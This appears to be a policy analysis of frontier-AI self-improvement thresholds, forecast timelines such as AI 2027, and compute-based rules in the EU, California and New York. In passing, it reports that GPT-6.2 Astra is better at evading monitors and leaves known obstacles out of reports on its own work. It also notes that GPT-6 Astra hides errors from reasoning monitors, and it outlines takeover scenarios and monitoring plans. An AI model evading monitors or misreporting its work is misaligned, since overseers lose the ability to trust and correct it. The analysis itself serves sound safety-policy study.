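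The framework uses High as an early warning for Critical. By the time a model reaches High, OpenAI is supposed to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it will need at Critical. But the only listed requirement is security, which protects against theft and does little to limit how OpenAI uses the model. OpenAI did add monitoring and alignment checks for GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi credits OpenAI for admitting that the model was High, but doubts that these measures would be enough when it mattered most.

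It is less clear whether the automated researcher would meet the Critical threshold. A system could run its own projects competently without being superhuman, which would not satisfy the first half of the Critical definition. But OpenAI wants to run its researcher on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and thousands of competent copies working day and night might speed up progress enough to satisfy the second half.

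OpenAI should therefore plan as if it will reach its Critical level at the same time as its March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher. It has not set a date for defining the safeguards standard that would let it continue development past that level. If the safeguards take a year to build, OpenAI must define the standard by March 2027, or it will either miss its target or break its own rule.

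### Problems with the Critical test

A 2026 forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that the Critical test comes too late, can't be measured and leaves the decision to OpenAI.

The complaint about lateness is mostly about the fivefold speed-up, which OpenAI itself labels a lagging indicator. The post estimates that roughly three years' worth of progress could happen before a model meets this test. It assumes that "several months" means six and that the pace jumps straight from normal to five times normal, which gives slightly less, 30 months of progress. If "several" means three months, the total is 15 months.

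But a sudden jump is unlikely. If the pace climbed steadily to five times normal over a year, that year would add three years' worth of progress, for a total of five and a half years. The post's figure is a reasonable middle estimate, and even 15 months is a lot to allow before stopping. As an example of a fivefold speed-up, the framework describes a step like the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 taking four weeks. At that rate, OpenAI could take six such steps in six months.

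The post also points out that Anthropic set its threshold at a twofold speed-up. This comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI's Critical level requires a halt, while Anthropic's threshold does not require a pause. A company can reasonably set a higher bar for a stronger response. A fairer comparison would be between Anthropic's threshold and OpenAI's High level, which has no numerical threshold.

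OpenAI would argue that the leading indicator, a superhuman research agent, should appear before months of fivefold progress, since sustaining that pace probably requires such an agent or something close to one. The post argues that this indicator also comes too late, because the model would already be better at AI research than the best people. Whether that leaves enough time depends on how quickly OpenAI notices such an agent, and the framework doesn't explain how to recognise one.

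The evidence supports the post on this point. The framework doesn't specify what counts as a generation of improvement, how to compare one generation with another, or how many months count as several. OpenAI has a rule for stopping at the Critical level, but it has published no test for whether a model has reached that level in self-improvement. The GPT-6.2 card's table of contents lists tests for Critical in biology and cybersecurity, but only tests for High in self-improvement.

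The post goes too far in suggesting that measurement error might hide a fivefold speed-up. In the estimate it cites of how fast pretraining is becoming more efficient, the top of the uncertainty range is about three times the bottom. Comparing two trends with that much uncertainty would still distinguish a fivefold speed-up from none, but not from a threefold one.

On self-certification, the post notes that in the system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier model, self-improvement was the only tracked category without outside evaluators. The Astra card had the same gap. It reports tests by SecureBio in biology and Irregular in cybersecurity, but OpenAI ran and interpreted all five self-improvement tests itself.

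This matters more for self-improvement than for the other categories because OpenAI is also trying to reach the ability by a deadline. It has a reason to accept weaker evidence that it has built an automated researcher and to demand stronger evidence that the researcher is Critical, even though much of the evidence will be the same. Its decision to rate GPT-6.2 Astra as High counts in its favour, although a High rating disrupts OpenAI's work far less than a halt would.

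The post proposes halting when an independent body judges that models have reached a time horizon of two months, and guesses that this is about two years away. Models may get there sooner. Two months of full-time work is about 334 hours, and METR's November estimate for the best public models was up to 27 hours, doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would reach two months around the end of 2027, a few months before OpenAI's target. The proposal is concrete, but testing it would be slow and expensive because it would require many tasks that each take a skilled person two months.

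### Openness, supervision and knowing when to stop

OpenAI argues that the public needs to know how AI is changing research inside the companies that build it, and that the law should require every developer to track and report this. It has published unfavorable results, including the 25 percent success rate on serving code. Outsiders can now use published numbers to debate the 2028 date, which they couldn't have done if OpenAI had kept its goal private.

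OpenAI's case for building an automated AI researcher is partly defensive, since the system could also do alignment research and help protect infrastructure from hostile AI. Pachocki calls the need for such defences the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Kahn finds this circular because the proposed defence against powerful AI is more powerful AI. Pachocki also wants outside bodies to enforce safety standards, hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common, and thinks no company has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

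He also says OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier, although he doesn't think a great acceleration is the right choice for the field as a whole. Anthropic gave much the same reasoning for dropping its promise to pause.

OpenAI says people will remain in charge, and wrote in September that they still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or release a system. This supervision is getting harder to provide. At 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, a researcher who spent an entire eight-hour day checking agents would have about ten minutes for each hour of the agents' work. Automated monitors must therefore do most of the checking. According to the passages of the system card that Zvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading some of these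 monitors and more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its own work.

In the same post that reported "strong progress" towards its 2028 goal, OpenAI wrote that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). Both statements can be true if the automated researcher stops short of full RSI, and in November OpenAI added that its reports should not be read as an intention to go all the way. But the framework defines Critical as fully automated AI research, so the Critical threshold separates the goal from what OpenAI can't yet do safely, and OpenAI has published no test for that threshold.

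Stopping at that boundary might also achieve less than expected. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, the computing power its teams used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in a week. The teams offset about 85 percent of that drop by moving computing power to other models. Those figures imply that the total fell by only about 2 percent. Restricting one model made sense when the danger was that model's skill at hacking. The danger from self-improvement is the pace of the whole research programme, so a halt would have to limit how much research OpenAI gives to agents, whichever model they run on.

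## Plans built on forecast dates: AI 2027 and its revisions

OpenAI sets its own target dates, but governments, security teams and outside safety researchers have to prepare for whatever the companies build, so they usually work from a forecast. The best known is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story released in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit. In the story, AI takes over AI research during 2027, and humans soon lose control of it.

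To turn a forecast into a plan, someone picks a date from it and counts back the time each safeguard takes to build. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August 2026, forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would keep over all its human programmers. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving by January 2030 and a 10 percent chance of arriving by June 2027. If a safeguard takes a year to build, an organisation planning for the January 2030 date can wait until January 2029 to start. An organisation that wants to be 90 percent sure of finishing in time would have had to start by June 2026, two months before the forecast came out.

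### The story and its purpose

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, wrote a forecast in 2021 of how AI would develop up to 2026. It held up well enough that OpenAI hired him, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He left in 2024 after a public dispute and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel. AI 2027 drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

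In the story, a fictional American company builds a superhuman coder in March 2027. Copies of the coder speed up research until, later that year, AI can do all of the research itself, and superintelligence follows by December. Meanwhile, China steals the company's model weights, and the AI doing the research turns out to have goals of its own. In one ending, the company keeps racing and the AIs kill everyone by mid-2030, while in the other, the company slows down and people keep control.

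At the launch, the AI Futures Project said Kokotajlo hoped the story would "rhyme with reality enough to help us all prepare for what's ahead". Its plot suggests what to have ready before the AI coders arrive: security that can stop a foreign state, ways to check whether automated researchers are trustworthy, and outside oversight of models the public hasn't seen. The AI Futures Project gave explicit advice only later, in suggestions for readers published in June 2025 and a full policy plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026.

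A plan shouldn't follow the AI 2027 scenario too closely, because each added detail makes a scenario less likely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent to the particular goal the AI has in the scenario. A security team can prepare for theft of the model weights without believing it will happen in the month described.

### How the authors got their dates

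*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a superhuman coder as an AI system that finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies at that speed for each of its research engineers, using 5 percent of its computing power. The paper uses two models to estimate when such a system will arrive.

The simpler model extends the trend in METR's time horizons. In March 2025, the best public model could complete 15-minute tasks with 80 percent reliability, and the authors put the doubling time at 4.5 months. They disagreed about the length of task a superhuman coder would have to complete. They gave a 40 to 45 percent chance that growth would speed up, with each doubling taking 10 percent less time than the last. Without the model's further adjustments, these figures give the following dates.

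| Task length a superhuman coder needs | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work (Jurkovic's median) | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years of work (Lifland's median) | April 2031 | April 2028 |

In the right-hand column, doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so models would master tasks of any length by the end of 2028. The authors were close to evenly split on whether growth would speed up, but that assumption changes the date by 16 months in one row and three years in the other.

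The second model starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that the authors expected AI systems to master in 2026. It then adds the time needed to close the gaps between those tasks and real work, such as huge codebases and vague goals with no automatic feedback. Lifland's median estimates for these gaps total about 42 months of progress at the 2024 pace. The model shortens this total because it assumes AI would help with the research along the way.

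A coding error exaggerated that help. In the authors' example, progress at the halfway point to the superhuman coder should have been 1.87 times as fast as normal, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. The error shifted the model's median by about nine months.

Lifland's final median was 2030, later than either model's, because he thought the models were probably missing something. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* records that he was glad he had chosen a later date. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes its authors' overall views as only partly based on their modelling and acknowledges how much they rely on intuition.

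### Why the title was a year nobody was sure of

Lifland's median was 2030, later than the year in the title. Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote in the first footnote that the scenario showed "something like our mode", meaning the single most likely year, and that their medians were somewhat later. A median is the date by which the event has a 50 percent chance of happening. The full distribution gives a probability to every year, including distant ones.

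The mode comes before the median when a forecaster thinks the event could be soon but might also take decades. Suppose someone gives 5 percent to 2026, 20 percent to 2027, 15 percent to 2028 and 10 percent to 2029, and spreads the other half thinly over everything later. The mode, or most likely year, is 2027, though there is an 80 percent chance that the event happens in another year or never. The median is the end of 2029.

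If nothing has happened by January 2028, the danger in the coming year will be almost the same as it was a year earlier, though a reader who planned only for 2027 will be tempted to relax. Having ruled out the first two years, the forecaster should then give 2028 a probability of 15 in 75, or 20 percent, compared with 21 percent for 2027 a year earlier.

Planning for the median is also a mistake if being late is harmful, since a safeguard ready on the median date has a 50 percent chance of being too late. And two people with similar medians can need different plans. These are the authors' forecasts for the automated coder in August 2026.

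| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland's and Halstead's medians differ by only a year, but their 90 percent dates differ by two decades. The last column matters most when deciding whether to fund a ten-year research programme, and the first is needed to decide when to secure a data centre.

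Newspapers mixed different kinds of estimate in January 2026. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* compared the scenario's 2027 date with a new estimate of the early 2030s for autonomous coding. The AI Futures Project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that this compared the mode of an old forecast with the output of a new model, which exaggerated the change. It conceded that it hadn't reported its medians very prominently.

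### Later, then sharply earlier

The authors' forecasts had moved later, though. The table gives their median dates for artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| When they said it | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
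| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In July 2025, Lifland moved his forecast date two years later after correcting the model and seeing evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. Second Thoughts, a blog on AI progress, noted that by the authors' own early grading, events were moving at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and AI's help to programmers had reached only 17 percent of what they had predicted.

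The forecasts then moved earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August his median was November 2027, and the authors judged that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace.

The August forecasts relied mostly on a new measure, the speed-up that AI gives a company's programmers. The authors subtract 1 from the speed-up, so that no help counts as zero, and assume that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were working twice as fast with AI, that the remainder doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would mean a speed-up of 20. The remainder would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

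| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 times | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 1.2 times | 5 months | May 2029 |

The second row uses a doubling time the authors derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, and the third uses the top of the range from an earlier METR study. The two sources have known biases in opposite directions, and the resulting dates are a year and a half apart.

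The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its study of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's model.

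All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development substantially. They mean an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Before the study, Kokotajlo gave this only an even chance of happening before 2029. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent. They based these forecasts partly on extending recent trends in several ways.

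| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of their speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the authors' main model, keeping only futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

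### How far to trust the new date

Most of the methods depend on METR's report or on Anthropic's figures about itself, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears, and an error in either source would move several dates at once. If the total speed-up were 1.3, the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be about 1.2 instead of 1.7, and the result would be much less surprising.

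The February date in the last row comes from keeping only the simulated futures that fit an event the model had given a 4 percent chance. This also assumes that something unlikely happened, when the model may have been wrong instead. The authors looked for what had gone wrong with their model and could not reach strong conclusions, so the date deserves less weight than its precision suggests.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first endorsed METR's findings but came to think people were revising their views too quickly. METR studied how fast AI is taking over AI research, but not whether an AI that excels at such research would soon excel at everything else, which may depend on slowly gathering data from other fields. This is a good objection to the forecast of 35 to 65 percent, but it weakens the forecast of a superhuman researcher much less, and that milestone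 matters most to anyone guarding a company's models.

Ramez Naam disputes the trend itself in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He finds that between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents could finish with 80 percent reliability grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's chart would predict. However, METR heard at Anthropic that the acceleration in research came mainly from AI assisting people. Research can therefore speed up while agents still fail at long tasks on their own, although a superhuman researcher would eventually have to succeed at them.

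Economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas say each unit of AI progress has been getting more expensive, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*. If ideas keep getting harder to find, faster researchers won't speed up progress indefinitely.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi gives a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a bit less than an even chance. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most people who fear an AI takeover still think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months. Planners should give 2027 a substantial probability, but be suspicious of a plan that would have looked foolish in January 2026, when the same forecasters expected to have years longer.

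### Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI

In March 2025, Anthropic wrote in recommendations to the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It used the term for a system that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, uses the same software and websites as a person working at a computer, works alone on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, and can operate laboratory equipment or robots through a digital connection.

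Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expects Anthropic's forecast to be clearly falsified by mid-2027. It also discusses how confident Anthropic was, since wording such as "we expect" implies a probability above 50 percent. A date without a probability is hard to plan around because planners can't tell whether it is a median or a worst case.

As of early December 2026, the forecast period has a few months left. AI has met the Nobel standard in mathematics by solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the field's most famous open questions. It is still far from meeting the requirement for long independent work. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed most four-to-eight-hour research tasks when working alone. The forecast will probably prove wrong as worded, though by a smaller margin than most people would have guessed in 2025.

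### Planning without a date

One response to uncertain timing is to plan for the earliest plausible date. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025), Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, asked what companies should do if an AI able to replace a top researcher arrived by 2027. He complained that none had published a detailed answer.

Hobbhahn's rough plan aimed, at minimum, to protect model weights and research secrets and to ensure that the first AI to substantially speed up safety research was not secretly working against its developers. It put deeper research second to measures a company could have in place within two or three years, such as keeping models' written reasoning readable, monitoring that reasoning, and limiting what a hostile model could do. Monitoring reasoning has already become harder, since GPT-6 Astra can hide most deliberate errors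 from a monitor that reads its reasoning.

This approach disadvantages work that takes a long time to produce results. Zvi considers a plan bad if it assumes more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback in case 2027 passes without the predicted events.

Google DeepMind's April 2025 paper on technical AGI safety aims for an "anytime" approach that avoids picking a date. It relies mainly on measures that fit into current methods of training and running models, so that the company could apply them quickly if needed. These include better oversight during training, monitoring, and control over who can use dangerous abilities. The approach is sensible for software but not for slow work such as data-centre security, and the measures may not carry over if a very different kind of AI replaces today's.

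A third method divides effort by probability times how much the effort would matter. Suppose a safety organisation has 100 staff and thinks dangerous AI will arrive either in 2027, with a probability of 25 percent, or in 2032, with a probability of 75 percent. Some projects help only in the first case and others only in the second. Suppose also that each doubling of the staff on a case lowers the chance of disaster in that case by a fixed number of percentage points. The best share of staff for 2027 is then

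share = *pm* ÷ (*pm* + (1 − *p*)*n*)

where *p* is the probability of 2027, *m* is the gain per doubling if AI arrives then, and *n* is the gain per doubling if it arrives in 2032.

| Gain per doubling, 2027 case | Gain per doubling, 2032 case | Best share for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 2 points | 50% |
| 2 points | 2 points | 25% |
| 0.7 points | 2 points | 10% |

The early case should get more than its 25 percent share of staff whenever *m* is larger than *n*. In the first row, increasing the staff on the early case from 25 to 50 lowers the overall chance of disaster by about 0.6 percentage points.

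Work on the early case may well matter more, because few other people will have time to contribute. If AI arrives in 2032, five more years of money and researchers will have gone into the problem, and the organisation can move all its staff to the later case once 2027 has passed. But *m* can also be very small. If nothing the organisation could finish by 2027 would change the outcome, it should put most of its people on the later case, however frightening the early case is. Projects that help in both cases are even better. Slow projects, such as training new researchers, can't wait until 2028.

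Organisations that distrust all these probabilities can test a plan against several scenarios. CFG, a European think tank, built a set of AI scenarios much as climate and energy planners do, starting with 25 factors that could shape events. In one, progress plateaus, with cheap local models becoming dominant by 2027. A plan that works in both that scenario and *AI 2027* doesn't depend much on the date.

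### Missed dates, races and resilience

When AI 2027 launched, critics said its title would damage its authors' credibility. *Comments on AI 2027*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the forecasters' medians were 2028, 2030 and 2033, so "their warning will be falsified immediately before it is needed." An AI 2027 author replied, correctly, that 2027 was roughly the most likely year for each of them, but many more people see a title than read a footnote.

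The authors have since repeated the mistake. The full title of the November update says the intelligence explosion looks set to happen "in 2027 after all", while the text gives probabilities and assumes no deliberate slowdown. If 2028 arrives without an explosion, opponents of regulation will quote the title. But the authors publish numbers and grade their own forecasts, so careful readers can judge whether a missed forecast was badly made or just unlucky.

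Dated scenarios may also feed a race, because a government that expects superintelligence within a year may rush to get it first. However, racing ends in catastrophe in AI 2027, and its authors now call for an industry-wide pause and an international agreement. The scenario probably added little to the pressure on companies, since OpenAI was pursuing its own date and both OpenAI and Anthropic already cited competitors as a reason to keep going. Its effect on governments is harder to judge, because officials may believe the date but ignore the warning about racing.

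Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in November 2026 that human and organisational change sets the pace of AI's effects, so they would put much less weight on the date itself. When a better model comes out, a hospital still has to buy the system, test it, retrain staff and settle who is liable before its work changes. On this view, society should invest in resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and failures, regardless of when the next capability arrives.

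This is convincing for jobs and public services, but less so for dangers that don't need anyone to adopt the technology. A company can use an automated researcher internally without any customers, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. Resilience is still a good investment because faster software repairs and better disease surveillance help in both 2027 and 2032. But these defenses take years to build, so funders have to decide which to build first, based partly on which dangers they expect soonest.

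## Thresholds and dates written into law: the European Union, California and New York

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts several times in 2026. Lawmakers can't amend a law every few months, so they need rules that still work when forecasts are wrong. The European Union, California and New York all use the amount of computing power used in training to determine which models they regulate, then require developers to write their own capability thresholds. The EU also asks developers to estimate when their models will cross the next threshold.

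### Why laws count operations

A company has to be able to tell whether a law applies to it. Training compute is a better test of this than capability, because a developer can calculate it in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. Training compute is also hard to hide, since it shows up in chip orders and electricity bills, and models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. Capability tests are poorly suited because the results arrive only after training and experts disagree about what they mean.

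The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure as California.

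An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40 percent of that. If renting the chip costs $2 an hour, these amounts of compute cost roughly the following.

| | 10<sup>25</sup> operations (EU) | 10<sup>26</sup> operations (California, New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 6.9 million | 69 million |
| Rental cost | $14 million | $140 million |
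| Time on 10,000 chips | 29 days | 290 days |

These costs leave out staff, failed runs and experiments, though newer chips are cheaper per operation. But hundreds of companies could afford $14 million.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about twice the training compute set as the EU's threshold. According to the Carnegie Endowment, outside analysts thought in October 2025 that only a few models had passed California's threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI.

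### A proxy that is wearing out

Epoch AI has estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that trend has continued, an ability that took 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train when the AI Act entered into force in August 2024 now takes about a tenth as many. At that rate, a model trained at the EU's threshold could match one trained at California's threshold about 27 months earlier.

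A strong model can fall far below the legal thresholds for training compute. DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests in January 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the model it was built on used about a third of the compute set as the EU's threshold. Models can also gain ability by reasoning for longer when they answer a question, which adds nothing to their training compute.

The EU's threshold may also come to cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face the systemic-risk duties. In a July 2025 statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP within a few years, and urged the European Commission to update the threshold or consider measures other than compute.

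A regulator that wants to cover only the most advanced models has to keep raising the compute threshold. One concerned with a fixed danger, such as a model that can help a novice make a pathogen, has to keep lowering it, because training a model with that ability takes less compute every year. The AI Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, so raising the threshold fits its purpose. But doing so would also leave more models with the dangerous abilities of earlier frontier models outside the strictest rules.

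The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and the Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model doesn't pose such risk. These two provisions matter more than the threshold itself because they let the Commission correct mistakes about individual models.

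California's definition of a frontier model is harder to change. SB 53 requires a yearly review of the definition, as the law firm ZwillGen notes, and the first is due by 1 January 2027. But the state's technology department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass. The legislature acknowledged in the law that smaller systems may pose risks that need legislation based on something other than compute.

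### A tier and a date in the EU's code

The European Commission appointed Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) to lead the drafting of the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025. Developers can choose to follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

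A company that signs must divide each main danger into "systemic risk tiers". It must define the tiers by what models can do, make them measurable, and include at least one that its model has not reached. It must also describe the safeguards it would need at each tier. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies still choose for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

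The company must then apply a safety margin when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements in the model after testing, tests that failed to draw out its full ability, and safeguards that someone has switched off or bypassed. Anthropic's contractor conversations, which went without classifiers for eleven months, are an example of the last problem.

For each danger with tiers, the company must also estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier any of its models has reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on forecasts produced with other companies, but it must explain its assumptions. After release, it must make its best efforts to gather information that would improve the estimate.

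This duty makes companies write down when they expect to reach the next tier, a forecast they need anyway to have their safeguards ready in time. If a company expects to reach that tier soon but hasn't started building the safeguards, a regulator who sees the forecast can ask why.

If a company can reasonably foresee that a model's risk will become unacceptable, the code also requires it to act before going any further with the model's development, release or use. Most of the voluntary policies require action only in response to a worrying test result.

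The estimates could quickly become outdated. Companies must reassess their frameworks at least once a year, or sooner if something material changes, but METR's time horizon, at its recent pace, grows tenfold in a year.

It is also unclear who would use the estimates. The code's chairs complained in 2025 that nobody at the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, had the job of studying where the technology was heading, and they recommended a dedicated foresight unit. The AI Office is well placed to compare forecasts because only it can see those of several competing developers side by side, but it needs staff to do so.

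### How OpenAI answered

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its public response to both the EU code and SB 53. It has three tiers for each of three risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

| Danger | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Removes the bottlenecks that stop small organisations from attacking at scale | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or carries out a new kind of attack, without human help |
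| Chemical and biological weapons | Gives novices with basic training meaningful help in making known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process itself |
| Loss of control | Matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and evades human control undetected |

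The public document contains no estimate of when OpenAI will reach any of these tiers. METR's template for such frameworks (2025) has a section called "Estimated timelines to higher tiers", so OpenAI didn't omit the estimates out of confusion about what the code calls for. OpenAI describes its document as a summary, and under the code, companies can give the AI Office a fuller version. The estimates may therefore exist, but the public can't check them.

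OpenAI has published dates for its goals, such as an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but not for when it expects its models to become dangerous. Anthropic has at least written that its systems might automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027.

Two other parts of the document seem to fall short of the code. The code requires tiers for four dangers, including harmful manipulation, such as large campaigns to sway an election. OpenAI has published no tiers for manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release works better against manipulation than testing beforehand. That may be right, but the code allows other criteria in place of tiers only for dangers outside those four.

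OpenAI's highest cyberattack tier, Tier 3, uses almost the same words as the Critical level in its Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in September 2026. The code requires a tier that the company's models have not reached. OpenAI no longer has one for cyberattacks, unless it has added a fourth tier in a version it hasn't published. Without a fourth tier, it also has no cyberattack tier left to forecast.

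In the Astra case, if OpenAI had published even a rough probability estimate in February 2026, when it first rated a model High in cybersecurity, outsiders could have pressed it to finish its safeguards standard for Critical models. OpenAI could also have learned how accurate its forecasts were before relying on them for biology or self-improvement.

### A start date that depended on standards

The EU's rules for "high-risk" AI apply to particular uses of AI rather than to the most capable models. One group of rules covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. The other covers AI in products, such as toys, that already have to meet EU safety rules. The duties include managing risks, keeping records and arranging human oversight.

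The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the first group and 2 August 2027 for most of the second. Companies were supposed to have detailed technical standards to follow, but the European standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline for writing them.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed that the duties apply six months after it confirmed that standards or other adequate guidance were available, or twelve months after for products. They would apply no later than 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for products.

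For example, if the Commission had given its confirmation on 1 March 2027, the hiring and credit rules would have started on 1 September 2027. A confirmation after 2 June 2027 would not have changed their start date, because the final date would have come first. The condition could therefore only bring the rules forward from the final dates.

The European Parliament and the member states dropped the condition and kept the final dates. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first group's duties would have started. It delayed those duties by 16 months and the second group's by 12.

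The argument for a condition is that a company can't sensibly comply with a rule until it knows what the rule requires. Without standards, each company has to pay lawyers and engineers to guess, and small companies can least afford that. Some companies would build the wrong controls and have to replace them.

The argument for a date is that companies can plan around it. Under the Commission's proposal, a bank might have had only six months' notice to change how it assesses loans. A condition also gives power to whoever can delay meeting it. Companies that must follow the standards help write them, and some would have had a reason to work slowly. A faulty hiring system harms the applicants it rejects whether or not the standards are ready.

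The fixed dates are the better choice, mainly because the condition could have gained at most some months and would have left everyone unsure when the rules would apply. But a date is only useful if people believe it, and the delay rewarded companies that had bet on it over those that spent money early to prepare for August 2026. More companies may bet on another delay before December 2027, particularly if the standards are late again.

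Unlike a capability threshold, which makes a duty start when the danger arrives, the Commission's condition would have made it start when the means of compliance were ready. OpenAI's rule for Critical models instead halts development when a standard is missing. Letting the duty wait for a while is probably tolerable for hiring software, but for a model that could help kill thousands of people, it would reward everyone involved for leaving the safety work unfinished.

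### What California and New York require

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer with a model above the compute line and more than $500 million in annual revenue must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The framework must describe the thresholds the company uses to decide whether a model could pose such a risk and the safeguards it applies. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

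The company chooses its own thresholds and can change them. According to the National Law Review, it must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. These summaries are confidential, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

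New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to amend it. The bill lawmakers first passed would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that ban and replaced much of the text with language that follows California's approach. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

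| | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Measurable tiers, including one not yet reached | The company's own | The company's own |
| Estimate of when the next will be crossed | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Changes to the framework | Sent to the AI Office within five business days | Published within 30 days, with reasons | Published within 30 days, with reasons |
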